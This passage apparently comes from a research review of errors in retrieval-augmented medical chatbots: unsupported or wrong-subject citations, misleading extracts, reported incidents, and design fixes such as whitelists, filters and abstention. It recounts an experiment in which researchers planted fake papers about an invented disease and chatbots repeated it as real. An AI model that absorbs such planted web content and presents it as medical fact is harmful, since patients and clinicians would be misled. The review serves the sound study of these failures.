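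The study's blinding also failed. The researchers removed all citations from the text so that reviewers would not know which answers had used the guideline, but the reviewers still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Recognizing these answers could have influenced their scores if they expected retrieval to help. They rated the GPT-5 system with the guideline at 3.80 for accuracy in the first round and 4.78 in the second.

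Vollmer and colleagues therefore put less weight on the human ratings. The automated judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because they validated it against the same reviewers. They acknowledge that close agreement might mean the judge shares the reviewers' bias. They give more weight to measures calculated directly from the search logs, such as the 92%, which show that the system found the right text but not that its answers were true.

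The fall in hallucinations remained after the researchers adjusted for answer length. The adjustment matters because answers with retrieval averaged 264 words, compared with 484 without, and shorter answers have fewer places for an error. Bias alone also seems unlikely to explain a fall from 42% to 4%. The benefit is probably real for this type of system, but this result doesn't justify expecting one as large when the corpus may not contain the answer.

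Finding the right text does not always prevent errors. DeepSeek had no flagged answers when the researchers gave it the correct guideline section directly. But *CARE-RAG* tested models on guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a trauma treatment, and found that errors persisted even when the models had the authoritative passages. Its questions required models to reason about a structured protocol, which may be harder than looking up a recommendation.

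### How much does a relevant citation tell the reader?

In theory, a reader can guard against retrieval errors by checking the citations. Kim and colleagues grouped the statements in the RAG answers by the kind of source the model cited, and counted how many in each group were true.

| Model | Cites a relevant passage | Cites an irrelevant passage | Cites a source it did not retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|
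| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8% | 85.5% | 85.0% |

For Llama, a statement with an irrelevant citation was more than twice as likely to be false as one with a relevant citation. For GPT-4o, both kinds of statement were about equally likely to be false. It probably drew most of these facts from its training and attached sources to them, so a clinician who found that one of its citations was irrelevant would usually be looking at a true statement.

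The table doesn't directly show whether citations support their sentences, because annotators judged each passage by whether it supported one of the facts that the answer needed. A passage that failed this test could still support the sentence that cited it, for example if that sentence gave a minor detail about side effects. To check this, researchers have to compare each cited passage with its sentence.

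### Real papers that do not support the claim

Invented references were the best-known citation fault of early chatbots, but they are now much less common in tools that search. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on cardiology topics and found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%). All ten came after the 11th place, and nine were on a new and broad topic.

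A citation can lead to a real paper that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations that AI agents gave while using search tools to research open biomedical questions. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, a language model judged that 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim. The figure was 10.6% when a model from a different family did the judging. Even on the lower estimate, citations to unsupportive papers were about 15 times as common as citations that led to no real paper. The study did not compare the models' judgments with those of medical experts, so the true rate could lie outside this range.

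One agent wrote that a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial in its text, but the PubMed ID it cited belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

PubMed numbers make this kind of mistake easy. They run in sequence and contain no information about the article, so a number with one wrong digit usually belongs to another real paper. *Med-V1* (2026), which introduces a small model for checking whether sources support claims, found very high rates of this error in citations by PubMed number and lower rates in ordinary reference formats. Checking that a link works will catch almost none of these mistakes.

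Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. *Med-V1* applied its checker to about 57,000 statements in clinical guidelines, each citing a single source. The checker rated 24.4% as strongly supported and 29.8% as partially supported, leaving nearly half with less than partial support. Some of these will be real faults in the guidelines, but a figure this high in documents written by expert committees may also mean that the checker is too strict. Other automated estimates of citation support could have the same weakness.

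### Quotations that support only part of a sentence

A source can be about the right subject and still support only some of what a sentence claims. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 SourceCheckup study used a language model to judge the web sources that models cited for medical questions, and found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that this was also true of models with retrieval.

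Zhang and colleagues tested whether exact quotations would solve the problem. They built a RAG system on four American guidelines about heart disease and diabetes, and wrote 222 questions with a language model's help. They instructed each of 14 models to follow every clinical claim with a short, word-for-word quotation from the guideline. Software checked that each quotation was real, and a language model judged whether the quotation alone supported all, part or none of the claim. All 14 models received the same retrieved sections, so differences between them can't come from the search.

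| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation supports at least part of the claim | Quotation supports the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

All percentages are shares of each model's claims. The two small models at the bottom often gave no quotation or altered the wording. The larger models quoted almost perfectly, but their quotations often covered only part of the claim. In the glucose example, a chatbot might write that two fasting results of 126 mg/dL or more diagnose diabetes in a person without symptoms, but quote only the line that gives the threshold. A reader in a hurry could easily miss that the quotation supports the threshold but not the need for two results.

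When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, they found full support for 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 92.7% of GPT-5.4's. The 37.1% for Claude Opus 5 therefore doesn't measure how often it was right, since most of the unsupported details were in the guideline but not in the words the model quoted. For about 15% of its claims, the second search didn't find full support either. A clinician who reads only the quotation can't tell these claims from the others, although the quotations were supplied to make that possible.

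### The right finding about the wrong drug

Some citations pass all the checks described so far but can still mislead. In an invented example, a clinician asks how well a newly approved psoriasis drug works, but the corpus contains no trial of it. The closest passage describes a trial of an older drug of the same class, in which 70% of patients had clear or nearly clear skin after 16 weeks. The chatbot replies that 70% of patients reach this result by week 16, and cites the trial. The trial is real and the chatbot reports the figure accurately, but the figure is for the older drug, not the one the clinician asked about.

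This is a wrong-subject citation. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) introduced the term "deceptive grounding", in their paper's title, for cases where a chatbot presents one drug's clinical evidence as evidence about another. They point out that such an answer can contain no hallucinations, cite only real sources and get near-perfect faithfulness scores. Automated checks usually split an answer into statements and look for each one in the retrieved text. A statement such as "70% of patients had clear or nearly clear skin after 16 weeks" doesn't name the drug, so it matches the psoriasis trial exactly even when the answer is about a different drug.

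Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models in a controlled experiment. Under the most difficult conditions, between 8% and 87% of answers contained the error, depending on the model. Models with extra medical training did no better, and some reached 86.7%. The researchers conclude that specialization makes the problem worse. This may be because medically trained models more readily use clinical evidence of any kind, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

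They also removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The wrong-subject citations disappeared, but the models began to invent evidence instead. In both cases, the models apparently failed because they lacked evidence about the drug in question and answered anyway, using another drug's results if the documents contained them and making up results if not. A team that measured only wrong-subject citations could mistake the switch to invented evidence for an improvement.

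The 87% rate came from deliberately difficult conditions, so it is a poor guide to everyday use. The researchers also examined a RAG system already in service, using 740 drug-disease pairs, and found a rate of 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. A retriever always returns its closest matches, so when a corpus holds little about a new drug, those matches will often be about older drugs. Clinicians are also more likely to need help with a drug they don't know, and less likely to notice that a figure looks wrong for it. The 7.8% and 13.6% rates come from one system, and other products may do better or worse.

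Caruzzo and colleagues tested a check for whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. It caught 98.7% of the wrong-subject citations, and 97.0% of its warnings were correct. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

Their figures cover only drugs. A chatbot can make the same mistake with patients, for example by applying the glucose threshold for pregnancy to someone who isn't pregnant. The prolactin answer in the Yale-led evaluation was broadly this kind of error. There seems to be no comparable estimate of how often these errors happen. They may also be harder to detect automatically, because a passage often names its drug in every paragraph but describes its patients only once.

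### Accurate extracts that mislead

An answer can also mislead when every sentence is true, about the right subject and fully supported by its source. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that such an answer may leave patients with a very different impression than reading the original page would.

Wong and colleagues give the example of a patient who is nervous about an operation and searches for its possible complications. A trusted website would usually describe the benefits of the surgery along with the risks, but a RAG system tends to answer the question narrowly and may extract only the risks. They warn that this can produce confirmation bias, in which the patient's fear grows because everything in the answer agrees with it.

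Suppose the page says that infection, bleeding and nerve damage can occur, that serious complications affect about one patient in 200, and that nine in ten patients have less pain a year later. (These figures are also invented.) An answer that lists only the three risks is accurate, and its citation fully supports it. But a patient who reads only that answer can't tell that these outcomes are rare, and might cancel an operation that would probably help.

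A good surgeon asked about complications would discuss them, but would also say how common each one is and compare the risks with those of leaving the condition untreated. The chatbot did answer the patient's question, and a long account of the benefits could sound evasive. Wong and colleagues support their argument with examples but don't estimate how often such answers change a patient's decision.

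The retriever can omit relevant evidence before the model writes anything. Because it selects text that resembles the question, a question about complications may return the passage describing them without the passage from the same page on how often they occur.

Checking the sentences one by one cannot reveal this omission, because each one is correct. A list of required facts, like the one Kim and colleagues used, could reveal it, but only if someone decided before the test that an answer about surgical risks must say how common they are. Without such a list, a reviewer has to read the source to find what the chatbot left out.

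## Have these errors been seen in deployed chatbots, and have they harmed patients?

Deployed chatbots have given people wrong medical answers, and doctors have reported at least one serious injury after a chatbot's advice. However, no public report appears to trace an injury to a document that a chatbot retrieved.

One reason is that outsiders rarely see what the chatbot retrieved. Kim and colleagues could read every passage their system retrieved and compare each answer with one written without documents. A patient usually sees only the final answer. An error in that answer might come from a bad document, the model's training, or a detail the patient left out. To show that retrieval caused the error, an investigator needs a record of the retrieved passages and, ideally, the chatbot's answer to the same question without them.

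### A skin disease that does not exist

In March 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, began publishing material about "bixonimania", a disease it had invented. The disease supposedly caused sore eyes and discolored eyelids in people exposed to too much blue light from screens. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers, she explains in the Scientific American podcast interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The team put out two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a website for studies that haven't been peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

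The papers contained obvious clues that they were fake. The text stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the Lying Loser".

Several chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Fanpage.it's *Il caso della bixonimania, la malattia inesistente*, an Italian news report, also includes Perplexity among these chatbots. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that one chatbot gave a prevalence of one in 90,000 people.

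Some of these answers replied to questions that already named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested more ordinary explanations, such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

Copilot may well have based its answer about bixonimania on a blog post it retrieved from the web. *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, dates the answer to April 13, 2024. The first fake paper appeared on April 26, so it can't have been the source. The blog posts had been online for about four weeks, and Copilot could search the web. It is unlikely to have learned about the disease from the posts in training, because developers normally collect training text months before they release a model.

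But nobody has published the pages that Copilot retrieved. A model can also make up an answer about a disease name it has never encountered, and it might describe such a disease as "relatively rare". Gemini's mention of blue light is harder to explain this way, unless blue light was already in the question.

Osmanovic Thunström puts more emphasis on training. She points to Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text, but also notes that chatbots now take in information from the live internet. Later answers could have come from either source. Asking the same model about the disease with its search tool on and then off would have helped to show which, but she doesn't describe such a test. Retrieval is a plausible cause, and probably the best explanation for Copilot's early answer, but the experiment didn't demonstrate it.

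The invented disease also entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited bixonimania as if it were real. *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the paper in November 2024. Its editor retracted the paper in March 2026 because, according to the retraction notice, it contained three irrelevant references, including one to the fictitious disease. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed with the decision.

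During those 16 months, a chatbot that searched only peer-reviewed journals could have found the disease in one of them. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real, but she gives no comparison of their answers before and after it appeared.

In 2026, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about the symptoms, and none mentioned bixonimania. When asked about it by name, all three said it was not a real disease. News outlets had widely covered the hoax by then, and the chatbots could have found that coverage, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would handle a false disease that no journalist had exposed.

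There are no reports of a chatbot's answer about bixonimania injuring anyone. In May 2026, a popular online thread wrongly claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with it. That number is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

### Half the answers to difficult questions

The bixonimania experiment shows that chatbots can repeat a planted falsehood, but it doesn't measure how often they give bad advice. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chatbots and Medical Misinformation* (*BMJ Open*, 2026), Tiller and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

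The researchers chose these subjects because misinformation about them is common, and they worded the questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. According to the journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. Presenting false balance between scientific and unscientific claims also counted against an answer.

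The experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. Ratings differed greatly between closed questions, which had a predefined answer, and open questions, which usually asked for a list. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports 25 closed questions per chatbot, so the following split can be calculated from the published totals.

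| Question type | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (125 answers) | 75 | 41 | 9 |
| Open (125 answers) | 51 | 34 | 40 |

About 7% of answers to closed questions were highly problematic, compared with 32% of answers to open questions. Part of the difference may arise because any item in a list can be harmful. An evaluation that uses only exam-style questions could therefore miss many of the worst answers.

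The chatbots nearly always answered with confidence and refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. They returned about 81% of the references the researchers requested, but the median completeness score was only 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that real users don't usually try to provoke bad advice, so their audit may overstate how common such advice is. It therefore doesn't show that half of all medical answers from chatbots are dangerous. A study by Draelos and colleagues used the kind of questions patients ask when seeking medical advice. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026).

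The *BMJ Open* audit doesn't establish whether retrieval contributed to the chatbots' errors. The researchers state that chatbots don't access live data by default. If so, most of the errors would have come from what the models learned in training. But several of these products could already search the web in February 2025, and the published results don't separate answers that used a search from those that didn't. Some references had invented titles, which suggests that the models generated at least some citations from their training data instead of copying them from retrieved papers.

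Newer chatbots still invent references. In the rosacea study, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, an audit of answers about a common wrist injury, reports better accuracy. Eight of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of these, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. No answer met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. Each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so this is weak evidence that one product is safer than another. A chatbot that was wrong 20% of the time would still have about a one in twelve chance of getting all 11 right.

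### Health summaries in search engines

Retrieval is easier to suspect as a cause of errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, because they draw on web pages. In January 2026, *The Guardian* published an investigation of the health advice in these summaries. One apparently told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* reports that Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could be really dangerous. Many people with the disease lose weight and need more calories.

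Another search was for the normal range for liver blood tests. The summary listed many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A reader could compare a result with the wrong range and conclude that an abnormal value was normal.

Both errors look like familiar retrieval failures, but the reports don't trace the advice to particular passages, so any explanation is a guess. The first summary may have applied general healthy-eating advice to patients with different needs. The second may have taken numbers from a page without the text explaining whom they applied to.

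The investigation also can't establish an error rate, because journalists look for striking failures rather than a representative sample of searches. Google responded that it works to make broad improvements.

The same story then appeared in an incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), reports that experts warned of worse health outcomes or more deaths. Its summary is marked as AI-generated and rests on press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence that anyone was hurt. The number of entries in such a database partly reflects how much attention journalists pay to a problem.

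### A 45% risk of embolism

Sina Bari, a surgeon who also works for an AI data company, had recommended a medicine to a patient who later brought a printed ChatGPT conversation to an appointment. The printout listed a 45% risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, from the medicine. In January 2026, Bari told the news site TechCrunch that he had traced the figure to a paper about a small subgroup of people with tuberculosis, and that it did not apply to his patient.

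This is a wrong-subject citation because the study covers the right drug but the wrong patients. A precise figure from such an obscure study seems more likely to have come from a search than from training data. However, Bari's account doesn't establish whether ChatGPT searched, and it is only one doctor's recollection.

The case also shows that an error can be dangerous even when the chatbot recommends nothing harmful. A patient who believed the figure might refuse a useful medicine. Bari noticed the error because the patient brought the printout. If the patient had stopped taking the drug at home instead, Bari might never have learned why.

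### Tools that clinicians use

Retrieval is less in doubt with literature assistants for clinicians. The most direct evidence of a retrieval error in a system already in service is the 7.8% rate of wrong-subject citations that Caruzzo and colleagues found. The misapplied evidence came from the documents the system had retrieved. The researchers tested the system's answers and did not follow patients, so they did not measure how often these errors caused harm.

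Similarly, neither the test of OpenEvidence's consistency nor the critique of its answer based on 2018 guidelines examined whether a doctor changed a prescription or a patient did worse.

A study of harm would also need a comparison group, because clinicians make mistakes without chatbots too. If a literature assistant led to two wrong prescriptions but prevented five others, counting only the errors it caused would make it look dangerous even though patients were better off overall.

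### Injuries with other or unknown causes

In the best-known injury, a man replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning, which can cause psychosis. The doctors who published the case did not have his conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him. It is also unknown whether ChatGPT had retrieved any documents.

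ECRI, a US patient-safety organization, included chatbots in its 2026 report on health technology hazards. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, ECRI found that chatbots had suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted substandard medical supplies and invented body parts. The article doesn't report whether retrieval caused these errors or how many patients they affected.

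Other harms may have little to do with medical documents. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 185 real-world reports. A chatbot can reinforce a person's delusion over a long conversation without retrieving anything.

A chatbot can also have the relevant medical knowledge and still misjudge the patient's situation. *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, a newsletter article, describes a test in which OpenAI's health product recommended emergency care in only half of the cases that needed it. The product did reasonably well with textbook emergencies such as stroke, but worse with early-stage ones such as the onset of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The article does not show whether retrieval played any part.

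A randomized trial by Oxford researchers, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, provides the strongest evidence that the conversation itself can be the problem. Nearly 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical situations and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, while a comparison group used whatever source they would normally use at home.

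When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models named one in about a third of cases, and did no better than the comparison group. Some users left out important symptoms. Others received a correct suggestion from the model but did not include it in their final answer.

Better documents would not have solved either problem. A retriever can't search for a symptom the user never mentions, and a correct passage doesn't help if the user overlooks the advice based on it. The participants responded to written scenarios rather than their own symptoms, so the trial measured poor decisions, not injuries. Still, it shows why an investigator shouldn't assume that bad evidence caused a bad outcome after a chatbot's advice.

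### Why nobody has a rate of patient harm

No published source appears to give a rate of patient harm from retrieval errors. Such a rate would require several figures that researchers haven't measured together in everyday use:

harm rate = chance of a retrieval error × chance that someone acts on it × chance that the action causes harm

As an invented example, suppose that 2% of answers contain a retrieval error, people act on 10% of those answers, and 5% of those actions cause harm. The harm rate would be 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 10,000 answers. If people acted on half of the answers with errors instead, the rate would be five times as high, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

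The rate from Caruzzo and colleagues covers only one type of retrieval error, and the later figures are even harder to obtain. Patients often use chatbots at home and may not tell their doctors. If a patient gets worse, the disease may be the cause, and the patient might have made the same decision after reading an ordinary web page.

Detecting rare harms also requires very large studies. If one consultation in 10,000 led to an injury, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 consultations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To tell whether the retrieved evidence contributed to the injury, they would then need the passages the chatbot retrieved in that consultation. Repeating the question might not retrieve the same passages, because the developer may have changed the model, the search software or the corpus by then.

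## Which design changes reduce these errors?

Researchers have no measured rate of patient harm, so they judge a design change by whether it reduces wrong answers. They have tried limiting the documents a system can search, improving the search, and changing what the system does when its sources disagree. Several of these changes help when the evidence is bad but lose some right answers when the evidence is good, so a clinician should ask a supplier for results in both situations.

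### Restricting the search to trusted websites

The simplest way to keep unreliable pages out of a web search is a whitelist, a list of the only websites the search tool may use. Masanneck and colleagues (2025) tested this on three Perplexity models in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*.

The researchers used 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. Each model answered every question four times with access to the whole web and four times with its search limited to the websites of the academy and its journals. The researchers also put the questions to the literature assistant OpenEvidence. Two neurologists rated the 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

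| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, guideline sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence scored 82.5%. Sonar, the weakest model, improved the most with the whitelist. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a better rating when they cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a news site or blog, but there was no significant association for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

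The whitelist had a smaller effect on wrong answers, the most dangerous errors. It cut Sonar's rate of wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7% on the open web, but hardly changed the rate in the two stronger models. Those models improved almost entirely because fewer of their answers were incomplete or slightly inaccurate.

The test also favored the whitelist, because the questions came from guidelines published on the permitted sites. Masanneck and colleagues note that OpenEvidence did about as well as the restricted models without being limited to those sites. They take this as a sign that source quality matters more than the match between sites and questions. But OpenEvidence is a separate product whose model is unknown, so the comparison only weakly supports this. They propose a better test, which would keep the same questions but restrict the search to European neurology guidelines.

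A whitelist approves whole websites, so it can let in outdated documents. The 1995 diabetes chapter, for example, is on a US government site that many people would put on such a list. A hospital should therefore ask who removes superseded editions, as well as which sites the system searches. A narrow list also leaves the chatbot with little to retrieve on other topics, such as kidney function when the list covers only neurology sites. Masanneck and colleagues suggest having another model choose the list for each question, but they haven't tested this.

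### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

Trusted documents don't help if the retriever picks the wrong passages from them. In the Yale-led evaluation, only 22% of retrieved passages were relevant. Kim and colleagues then tested two fixes.

One design change adds a second model that checks each retrieved passage and removes those it classifies as irrelevant before they reach the main model. Another has the main model draft an answer, which the retriever then uses as the search query instead of the original question. A long case description may never name the disease, but a draft answer usually does, so the draft resembles the useful passages more closely.

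When Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to pick out relevant passages, it kept only 32% of the relevant passages. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B as a filter on 3,200 passages labeled by experts. It kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of everything it kept was relevant. For a typical question with 16 retrieved passages, 3.5 of them useful, the trained filter would keep about four, of which 2.3 would be useful. The main model would receive far less irrelevant text, but would also lose a third of the useful evidence.

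On one set of exam questions, rewriting the query raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%. These figures are approximate because the trained filter, not experts, classified the passages as relevant.

The researchers then measured accuracy on five sets of medical questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 16 retrieved passages.

| Question set | No retrieval | Standard RAG | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
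|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.6% |

With both the filter and rewriting, Llama did better than without retrieval on all five sets, although the gain on MMLU-Pro was under one point. The filter alone did better than the two together on MedMCQA, as did rewriting alone on MMLU. The largest gain that Kim and colleagues report, 12 points on MedMCQA, came with 32 passages instead of 16.

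GPT-4o gained much less. Without retrieval, it already scored 92.2% on MedQA, 93.0% on MMLU and 86.4% on MMLU-Pro. Standard RAG lowered all three scores however many passages it supplied, and even with both repairs GPT-4o did no better than it had without documents. On the harder sets, the repairs raised its accuracy by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 points on MedXpertQA. Newer models may have even less to gain on exams like these. But the exams mostly test settled knowledge, and hospitals want retrieval for recent guidelines and local protocols that a model can't have learned.

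Changing the retriever made no consistent difference. Kim and colleagues compared an older keyword method with a newer embedding model, and neither was best on every set. A supplier who advertises a better search engine should therefore be able to show how many of the passages it returns are relevant to clinical questions.

Both repairs take extra computing, because the system has to draft an answer and judge every passage before it replies. Rewriting can also misdirect the search, since a draft that names the wrong disease tends to retrieve passages about that disease. Neither repair is designed to detect false or outdated text, so a relevance filter would probably keep the 1995 chapter.

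### Declining to answer when sources disagree

If conflicting pages get through, the system can abstain. Researchers judge abstention by selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions the system chooses to answer:

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

Selective accuracy means little without the share of questions answered. A chatbot that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 9 right has a selective accuracy of 90%, but leaves 90 unanswered.

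An obvious approach is to answer only when the model is confident, but models are often confident when the retrieved page is wrong. Han and colleagues therefore trained a small detector to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong despite high confidence. The detector uses the model's confidence and the vectors for the question and pages. The abstention score combines this risk with the confidence itself:

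score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × estimated risk

An answer with 95% confidence and an estimated risk of 60% scores 0.175. One with 80% confidence and a risk of 10% scores 0.35, so the system ranks it higher. The system gives answers that score above a chosen cutoff and abstains on the remaining questions.

The researchers tested the score on the pairs of health web pages from HealthContradict, with the six open models from their experiments on page order. The table gives average selective accuracy.

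| Evidence | Target share answered | Confidence alone | Conflict-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect page only | 100% | 41% | 41% |
| Incorrect page only | 75% | 40% | 47% |
| Incorrect page only | 50% | 40% | 61% |
| Incorrect page only | 25% | 39% | 73% |
| Both pages, incorrect first | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Both pages, incorrect first | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| Both pages, incorrect first | 50% | 78% | 88% |
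| Both pages, incorrect first | 25% | 80% | 94% |

Confidence alone was useless when the only page was incorrect. The new score did much better, but 27% of the answers it rated safest were still wrong.

When both pages were present, answering only about half the questions raised accuracy from 70% to 88%. Per 100 questions, a system would give roughly 43 right answers and 6 wrong ones, instead of 70 right and 30 wrong. It would leave 51 questions unanswered, about 27 of which it would have got right. Withholding that many right answers to avoid errors may be sensible for questions about drug doses but annoying for questions about diet.

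The bottom row for each kind of evidence somewhat overstates the new score's advantage, because at the 25% target the confidence method answered about 39% of questions on average, partly because many answers had tied scores. But this mismatch doesn't explain the whole advantage. For Meditron3-8B with both pages present, each method answered about 23% of questions, and the new score still led by 98% to 79%.

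A bigger problem is that Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of evidence. A deployed chatbot can't identify when all the pages it retrieved are incorrect, so it couldn't select the right detector. The 920 pairs of pages also come from only 81 questions. If the same questions appeared in both the training and test data, the detectors may have learned which questions the models get wrong rather than how to recognize unreliable evidence.

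The results also cover only the two hardest conditions. With a correct page, the models answered 91.6% of questions correctly, so a system that declined half of those questions would withhold at least 42 correct answers per 100 questions. A supplier that offers abstention should report both selective accuracy and the share of questions answered, for good and bad evidence.

### Estimating how reliable the documents are

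A system could avoid some unnecessary abstentions by estimating which source is more likely to be right. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) argue that this requires an estimate of how often the documents are right, like p in the probability rule for a rational reader. They score systems per 100 questions, adding one point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving zero for abstaining.

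If a system always treats its documents in the same way, its score depends directly on f, the share of documents that are right:

overall score = f × score with right documents + (1 − f) × score with wrong documents

With an ordinary prompt, the open model Qwen3.5-35B scored 70.5 when the supplied facts were right and −63.9 when they were wrong. Its overall score would be 57.1 if 90% of documents were right and 3.3 if half were. A test that used only correct documents would not reveal this weakness.

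A system that reacts only to how much a document disagrees with the model can increase errors. AdaCAD, for example, gives a document more influence the more it changes the model's word probabilities. When Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly from memory but the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD raised the rate of wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7%. It also had the best score of any method when the supplied facts were right.

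The system that Pham and Tran built works in four steps:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question. It does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained component estimates how likely each note is to be true.
3. The model reads the documents and the notes, and reports separately what each source supports.
4. Another trained component estimates the probability that each possible answer is right. The system gives the most probable answer if it exceeds 50%, and otherwise abstains.

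The user can adjust the last step by stating how often the documents are right. In training, the documents were right in one case out of four, or odds of 1 to 3. If the user enters 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the system multiplies the odds of every document-based answer by 27. An estimated probability of 20% then rises to 87%, so a careless setting can make a doubtful answer look reliable.

The main test used 675 general-knowledge questions with facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each question came with four versions of the facts.

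| Facts supplied | Qwen, ordinary prompt | Qwen, new system | Llama, ordinary prompt | Llama, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70.5 | 64.3 | 55.7 | 57.6 |
| Key fact missing | 37.3 | 44.1 | 31.7 | 37.6 |
| Wrong | −63.9 | 17.9 | −19.1 | −4.1 |
| Right and wrong together | 46.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 48.9 |

Qwen gained nearly 82 points when the facts were wrong and lost about 6 when they were right. The system helped Llama in all four cases, but Llama still gave more wrong answers than right ones when the facts were wrong.

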